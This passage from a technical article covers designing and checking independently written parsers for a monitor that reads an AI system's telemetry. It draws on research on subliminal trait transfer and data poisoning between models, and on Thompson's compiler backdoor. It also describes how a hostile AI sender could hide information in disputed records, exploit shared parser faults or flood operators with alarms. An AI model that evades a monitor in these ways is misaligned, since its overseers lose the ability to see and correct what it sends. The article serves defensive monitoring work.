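| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

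Chance alone would rarely have produced more than about 4%, so it can't easily explain even the 14% in the last row. But the gap between the first row and the rest is large. The percentages also depend on the training settings that Tang and colleagues tried, so they aren't the odds for any real pair of models.

Among the OLMo models, the share was 37% when only the starting weights were the same, 48% when only the training text was the same, and 37% when both differed. Shared training text may therefore matter as much as shared starting weights.

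Other researchers consider the effect fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. A Qwen model that had acquired a preference for wolves mentioned a wolf in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 12.9% when the system prompt was empty, not far above the original 8.9%. Tang and colleagues did find the effect after training all the weights, but in a much smaller model.

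In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a harmful trait, which is closer to the present concern than a preference for wolves. They instructed a teacher model to be evil, had it write data on an unrelated task and filtered out explicit signs of the trait. The student model gave unsafe answers to 10.7% of test questions after training on 10,000 examples and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for the control. In other experiments, traits also passed between different model families, though less clearly.

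Filtering the training data is not a dependable defence against hidden biases. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) describes earlier work in which no tested method of cleaning or checking the data reliably removed or detected a hidden bias. The paper's own method scored 0.83 at identifying the topic of the bias when the teacher model was known and 0.46 when it was not, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A record of which models supplied the training data would therefore make such biases easier to find.

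These experiments show that training on another model's outputs can pass on more than their visible content. They don't show that a trait acquired this way affects the code a model writes, or that a model would write a weaker parser because a related model is being monitored. That possibility is still worth guarding against, and having an unrelated model write the code makes it less likely.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's check

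Programmers have faced a similar problem with compilers. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described altering a C compiler so that it inserted a hidden flaw into another program and the same alterations into every new copy of the compiler. He could then remove the alterations from the compiler's source code, and anyone who read it would find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" can protect people who use untrusted code.

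In *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2010) proposed checking a suspect compiler, A, with a second compiler, T.

1. Use T to compile A's source code. The result, B, contains different machine code from A because a different compiler produced it. But if the source code really is A's, B should do the same job as A.
2. Use B to compile A's source code again. Since A and B do the same job, B should now produce an exact copy of A.
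3. Compare the result with A, bit by bit. If they match, A contains nothing that its source code doesn't show, because A took no part in producing the copy.

The method works only if the compiler always gives the same output for the same input. To confirm this, Wheeler first checks that A can reproduce itself. He demonstrated the method on the Tiny C Compiler, with gcc as T.

T can have flaws, and even hidden alterations, as long as they do not affect this comparison in the same way as A's. Ideally, T is a separate program that no version of A has ever compiled. A compiler older than A is a good choice because its makers could hardly have prepared it for A before A existed. An older version of A is less convincing because both versions may have inherited the same alteration.

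Much of this reasoning applies to code writers. The model that writes the code doesn't have to be perfect, but it should be unlikely to share the monitored model's problems. Choosing an older model also helps, because a model finished before the monitored model existed cannot have learned from its outputs. The monitored model may still have learned from the older one, or both may have learned from a third.

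The exact comparison has no equivalent for parsers, because two models given the same specification will write different programs, and both can be correct. The commissioner can only compare results on particular messages, so agreement is much weaker evidence than a match between compilers. Wheeler's check also shows only that machine code matches its source code, while the main concern here is a mistake in the source code.

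In another respect, the commissioner is better off than Thompson's readers, because a model's mistakes in a parser are in the source code, where people can find them. A parser for a simple format is short enough to read in full. People can then use Wheeler's method to check the compiler that turns this code into a running program.

### Four ways to reduce the dependence

The easiest change is to choose an unrelated model, which need not mean worse code. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, 80.0% of GPT-OSS's programs passed every test, as did 78.9% of those by DeepSeek-V3.2, which comes from a different developer. But for the weakest models, the figure was below 30%, so choosing a model only because it is unrelated could result in much worse code. Checking a model's lineage also takes time, and using an online service means sending a private specification to another company. Running an open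 model locally avoids that but requires suitable hardware.

A person can write one of the versions, which also gives the benefit that Almeida and colleagues found in human–model pairs. This is probably the most expensive option, because the programmer must write and test the version, then update it whenever the format changes. The programmer also must not use the monitored model or its relatives as a coding assistant, or the version may share the lineage it was meant to avoid.

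A generator such as EverParse is a third choice, if the format suits it. The main drawback is the expert time needed to write the format description and check it against the specification. A relative of the monitored model should not write that description, because the proof would not reveal a misreading shared with the sender.

People can also review what the models write, but this takes hours of skilled work for each version and more after every change. Five quickly written versions may therefore take more work to review than one good one. Reviewers also miss mistakes, especially in long programs. If time is short, they should start with the specification and the hand-built tests, because an error there affects every version, and then read the code that handles lengths, counts and checksums.

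With a small budget, a sensible combination is a parser written by an unrelated model, test messages written by a person, and human review of the most important code. If a relative of the monitored model is by far the best code writer available, it can still write one version, provided that another comes from an unrelated source and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the two disagree. The unrelated version can then expose a misreading that the related one shares with the sender, but there will be more false alarms to investigate.

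## A worked example: judging three versions of a telemetry parser

Suppose an AI system sends telemetry, or routine status readings, to a monitor over a one-way link, and the operator has commissioned three parsers to read it. The format, versions and counts in this example are invented. Every record is exactly 32 bytes long.

| Bytes | Field |
|---|---|
| 1 | Type of reading |
| 2 | Length of the content, from 0 to 24 |
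| 3–26 | Content, followed by zeros if it is shorter than 24 bytes |
| 27–30 | Time in milliseconds |
| 31–32 | Checksum |

A parser must reject any record with a length above 24 or a wrong checksum. Version A is in C++, version B is in Java and version C is in Rust. Models from three companies wrote the versions, and none of these models is related to the monitored system.

A person wrote the test program, which chooses each correct result before building the record. It gives most records an ordinary length between 4 and 20 and a few an unusual one. Out of 100,000 random records, A fails on 200, B on 150 and C on 100. A and B fail together on 90, A and C on 80, and B and C on 75. These pair counts all include 70 records on which all three versions fail. Separating the groups gives:

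| Versions that fail | Records |
|---|---|
| None | 99,725 |
| Only A | 100 |
| Only B | 55 |
| Only C | 15 |
| Only A and B | 20 |
| Only A and C | 10 |
| Only B and C | 5 |
| All three | 70 |

### Measuring the overlap

If A and B failed independently, they would be expected to fail together on 200 × 150 / 100,000 = 0.3 records. They actually do so on 90. With the formulas for $Z$ and φ used for the earlier experiments,

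$$Z = \frac{90 - 0.3}{\sqrt{0.3}} \approx 164, \qquad \varphi = \frac{90 - 0.3}{\sqrt{200 \times 150 \times 0.998 \times 0.9985}} \approx 0.52.$$

| Pair | Expected together | Observed | $Z$ | φ | Share of the better version's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.30 | 90 | 164 | 0.52 | 60% |
| A and C | 0.20 | 80 | 178 | 0.57 | 80% |
| B and C | 0.15 | 75 | 193 | 0.61 | 75% |

The last column is easier to interpret than φ. A fails in 80% of the cases where C fails, so A is a poor safeguard against C's mistakes, even though a supplier might present a φ of 0.52 as moderate.

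A majority vote fails on 20 + 10 + 5 + 70 = 105 records, 45 fewer than the single-version average of 150. If the versions failed independently, a majority vote would fail on only about 0.65 records. C alone fails on 100, so the operator would do better to run only C.

### Finding the shared fault

All 70 records that defeat every version have a length between 25 and 30. The relevant lines of version C, where positions count from zero, are:

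```rust
let n = record[1] as usize;
if n > record.len() - 2 { return Err(Reject); }
let content = &record[2..2 + n];
```

The second line checks that the content ends inside the record, but nothing checks the length against the limit of 24. If the length is 28, the parser returns the 24 bytes of the content field and the four bytes of the time after it as content. A and B have the same bug and return the same 28 bytes. A memory-safe language can't prevent this because every byte lies inside the record.

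Real parsers have had similar faults. *VUPER* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes one in an older version of srsRAN, an open-source program for mobile networks. A list could hold at most 11 items, but its four-bit length field could contain a larger number. The parser didn't check the length, so a longer list made it write past the end of its array.

The fix is to compare `n` with 24. The operator should send each code writer the rule and a failing record and let it repair its own version, because pasting one patch into all three would give them shared code.

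If the repairs change nothing else, A now fails on 130 of the same records, B on 80, C on 30 and the majority vote on 35. Repairing one shared fault has removed 70 of the vote's failures, whereas voting had removed only 45 compared with the average version. The average is now 80, so voting still removes 45, but C alone still fails on fewer records than the vote.

The next largest group is the 20 records on which A and B outvote C. They all have a length of 0, which the specification allows but A and B reject. Correcting this error leaves 15 failures for the vote and 30 for C. After this second repair, voting is better than the best single version for the first time. The operator needs new records to confirm these figures, because the repairs were based on the old ones.

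### Three rules for combining the results

The operator can combine the versions in other ways. With a majority vote, the monitor stores any result that two versions agree on and ignores the third. It can instead accept a result only when all three agree, and set the other records aside. Or it can store the majority's result provisionally and raise an alarm if any version disagrees.

The table assumes that versions failing together return the same wrong result, as they do with the length fault. An error counts as missed if the monitor stores a wrong result without an alarm.

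| Rule | Missed errors before the length repair | Missed errors after it | Alarms | Records set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 105 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only if all agree | 70 | 0 | 0 | 205 |
| Alarm on any disagreement | 70 | 0 | 205 | 0 |

The 205 disagreements are the records on which one or two versions fail. The length repair doesn't change that number, because all three versions agreed on the 70 records it corrects. The majority is right in 170 of the 205 disagreements and wrong in the other 35.

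If a monitor set records aside without raising an alarm, a sender could hide information in records that the versions disagree about. The best choice for a monitor is to combine the last two rules. It accepts a result only when all the versions agree, and otherwise keeps the record's raw bytes and raises an alarm.

This can produce too many alarms. If live traffic were like the tests, a link carrying 1,000 records a second would produce about two alarms a second. Ordinary traffic should contain far fewer odd records than the tests, but a hostile sender could repeat a record that causes a disagreement until the operator starts ignoring the alarms. Grouping alarms by cause and fixing every known disagreement before the monitor goes into service both help.

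Some alarms are caused by the messages rather than by a fault in the versions. Zhou and colleagues built a parser for UPER, a compact binary format used in mobile networks, and proved important properties of it. They then gave it and several existing parsers real 4G and 5G messages. The existing parsers accepted all of them. The verified parser rejected 3,906 of the 18,499 messages from one operator's 5G network, because those messages included default values that the standard requires senders to omit. A monitor that compared this parser with the others would have raised an alarm on 21% of that operator's 5G messages. A majority vote would have overruled the verified parser, even though it was the only one that enforced the rule.

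### Why the versions need separate processes

So far, a failure has meant a wrong result on one record. When two correct versions outvote a wrong one, all three are still ready for the next record. But if A crashes and nothing restarts it, only B and C can vote on later records, and there is no majority when they disagree.

If the three versions run in one process, a crash in any of them can stop the others and the program that compares them. The monitor is then more fragile than it would be with a single parser, because if each version crashes on a different record, the sender can stop the monitor with any of three records instead of one.

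The worst case is a compromised version. A memory error in A, the C++ version, might let the sender run its own code in A and make A return the same wrong result as B or C. Before the repairs, B or C fails on 175 of the test records, so the majority could be wrong on up to 175 records instead of 105. If the monitor accepts only unanimous results, a wrong result gets through only when B and C both fail, which they do on 75 records. The sender could also make A disagree on every record and flood the operator with alarms.

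These figures hold only if A runs in its own process, where it can't overwrite the other versions' results. *N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues) proposes running automatically diversified variants of a program on the same input, so that an attacker has to compromise all of them with that one input. Separately written parsers also have to be isolated from each other for this defence to work.

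If each version runs in its own process, the operating system keeps their memory separate. A small program can pass every record to all three versions and collect their results. It should limit each version's time and memory, and treat a late or missing result as a disagreement. If a version crashes, the program should restart it and keep the record that caused the crash.

The versions also shouldn't share writable storage. *n-m-Variant Systems* (2019), which is about web applications that regularly restart their servers, explains that a compromised server can alter stored data, and a restarted one may be compromised again as soon as it reads that data. A parser for this format doesn't need a disk or a network, because it only has to receive 32 bytes and return a result.

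The program that compares the results reads bytes from a process that the sender may control. If the results have a fixed size and layout, the program can compare them byte by byte without a complicated parser.

Separate processes don't help when all the versions accept the same bad record, because the harm can then occur in the program that uses the result. Zhou and colleagues found a bad message that caused harm after it was accepted in OpenAirInterface, another open-source program for mobile networks. Its phone software accepted a list of seven or more network names, although the standard allows only six. The software crashed later when storing the number of the chosen network in a field that only holds 1 to 6. In the example, the program that receives the content should therefore also refuse anything longer than 24 bytes.

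### Comparing versions without an oracle

The operator could find the 70 shared failures because the test program had the correct results. Without those results, the operator can still use differential testing, which means giving the same input to several implementations and investigating any difference in their output. Because no one has to supply correct results, this method can easily run on millions of altered records.

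At least one of the three versions fails on each of 275 records. Differential testing would reveal the 205 on which the versions disagree, or about three quarters. It would miss the other 70, where all three return the same wrong result, and requiring a unanimous vote would not catch those errors either.

Disagreements do give a minimum for the number of errors. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, start from the observation that when two programs disagree, at least one must be wrong. If one model writes both programs in separate attempts, it follows that

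$$P(\text{two programs disagree}) \le 2 \times P(\text{one program is wrong}).$$

The same reasoning applies to A and B. They disagree on 170 records, 110 where only A is wrong and 60 where only B is. Together they must therefore have at least 170 failures, an average of at least 85 each. Their true average is 175, because each of the 90 joint failures counts as a failure for both but produces no disagreement.

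Valentin and colleagues tested the method on 590 short Python tasks from two benchmarks. They had 16 models write ten programs for each task and ran the programs on 1,000 inputs. When a model's programs made errors on a task, they disagreed with each other in about two thirds of cases. With two programs by GPT-4o, that share was 40% on one benchmark and 33% on the other, and with 50 it was just over 80% on both. On the harder benchmark, an average of 19% of the results were still wrong on tasks where a model's programs never disagreed.

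They report no false positives, but the proof assumes that each task has exactly one correct answer for every input. A vague specification breaks that assumption. *CornerCase* (2026), which compares implementations of network protocols, found that some differences came from a wrong configuration or from behaviour that the specification arguably allows. Its tool uses a language model to explain each difference and rate how likely it is to be a real bug, from 0 to 10, so people can check the likeliest bugs first.

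Zhou and colleagues measured what differential testing misses in real parsers. They tested 11 parsers using their own verified parser as the oracle, and found 20 types of departure from the standard. They then compared five open-source parsers with each other, without the oracle, on messages between vehicles. This comparison found five of the 14 types that were relevant to it.

Of the nine it missed, four were present in every parser, so they produced no differences. One of these was accepting a length written in more bits than necessary. The other five affected only some of the parsers, but one parser differed from the rest so often that it may have hidden rarer differences. Version A could do the same in the example, since it accounts for 100 of the 170 records on which a single version is wrong. Fixing the worst version first makes the remaining disagreements easier to study.

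Deliberately invalid messages did even worse, finding only two of the 14 types, because the generator mostly altered simple values rather than the format's more complicated features. The verified parser's score of 14 out of 14 means little, since the list came from that parser. The parser could also be too strict. In one set of tests, about 10% of its recorded differences from a common parser arose because it required unused bits to be zero, which the standard does not clearly require.

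### What a clean run leaves out

Suppose that, after more repairs, the operator runs 100,000 fresh random records and never sees all three versions fail together. That doesn't mean they never will. If they failed together on a proportion $p$ of such records, the chance of a clean run would be $(1-p)^{100{,}000}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.00003.$$

With 95% confidence, the rate of joint failure is at most about 3 in 100,000. On a link carrying 1,000 records a second, this limit would still allow almost two joint failures a minute.

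It also applies only to records that come from the same random generator. Suppose all three versions treat the largest possible time, 4,294,967,295, as "no time available" and reject the record, although the specification allows that value. If the generator is equally likely to choose any time, 100,000 records have about a one in 43,000 chance of including that value. The operator would need nearly 13 billion records for a 95% chance of finding the fault. A sender who knows about the fault can make all three versions fail every time by using that value.

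In *Redundancy and diversity in security* (2004), Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability is a valid way to reason about security as well as reliability, and that some basic lessons from reliability carry over. But the relevant probability here is that the sender finds a shared fault, which the failure rate on random records does not measure.

A one-way link makes the search for shared faults harder. Zhou and colleagues explain that an attacker can identify a phone's maker by sending unusual messages and seeing which ones the phone accepts. A sender that gets no reply can't do this, but it can still search for shared faults in its own parsers.

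The operator can test small fields completely. The length field is one byte, so 256 otherwise correct records, one for each value, would have exposed both the missing limit and the rejected zero. For larger fields, the tests should include the lowest and highest allowed values and the values just outside them, which would also have caught the fault in the time field. Testing still can't cover every combination of fields, which only a proof can do.

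### The record to demand

A supplier who claims the versions are diverse should be able to provide a record that lets someone else repeat the calculations. For the telemetry parser, a reviewer should ask for the following.

| Entry | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Origin | The model, coding agent, language, prompt and libraries for each version, and the number of rejected attempts |
| Specification | The exact text and examples that each code writer received, and every later change |
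| Tests | The program that built the records, its random seed, and the source of the correct results |
| Results | The output of every version on every record, with random and boundary tests kept separate |
| Overlap | Failures for each version, each pair and all three, with the number of identical wrong results |
| Disagreements | The record, the three outputs and a verdict for each kind of disagreement |
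| Faults | The cause, the versions affected, the repair and the result on fresh tests |
| Combination | Missed errors and alarms under the chosen rule, compared with the best single version |
| Isolation | What happened when someone deliberately crashed, delayed and corrupted each version |

The raw outputs are needed because a list of passes and failures would not show which wrong results were identical. For each failed test, Ron and colleagues also recorded the input and the part of the output that was wrong, which helped them trace failures in different languages to the same mistake about circles.

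The reviewer also needs evidence that the tests are thorough. Nogueira and colleagues' tests exercised an average of 94.8% of the branches in their reference programs. The tests also detected 86.1% of the small changes the researchers deliberately made to those programs. If a supplier's tests miss most such changes, a low number of shared failures may only mean that the tests are weak.

The verdict on a disagreement between versions should allow for "uncertain" as well as "bug" and "no bug". *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends separating whether behaviour differs from whether it is wrong, and describes a study that also had a category for uncertain cases. Each uncertain case for the parser should lead to a clearer rule in the specification.

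Finally, the reviewer should choose new test records that neither the supplier nor the code writers have seen, run the versions on them and compare the results with the record. If the supplier can't provide the versions and their outputs for this check, the reviewer should assume that all three parsers may fail together as often as the best one fails.
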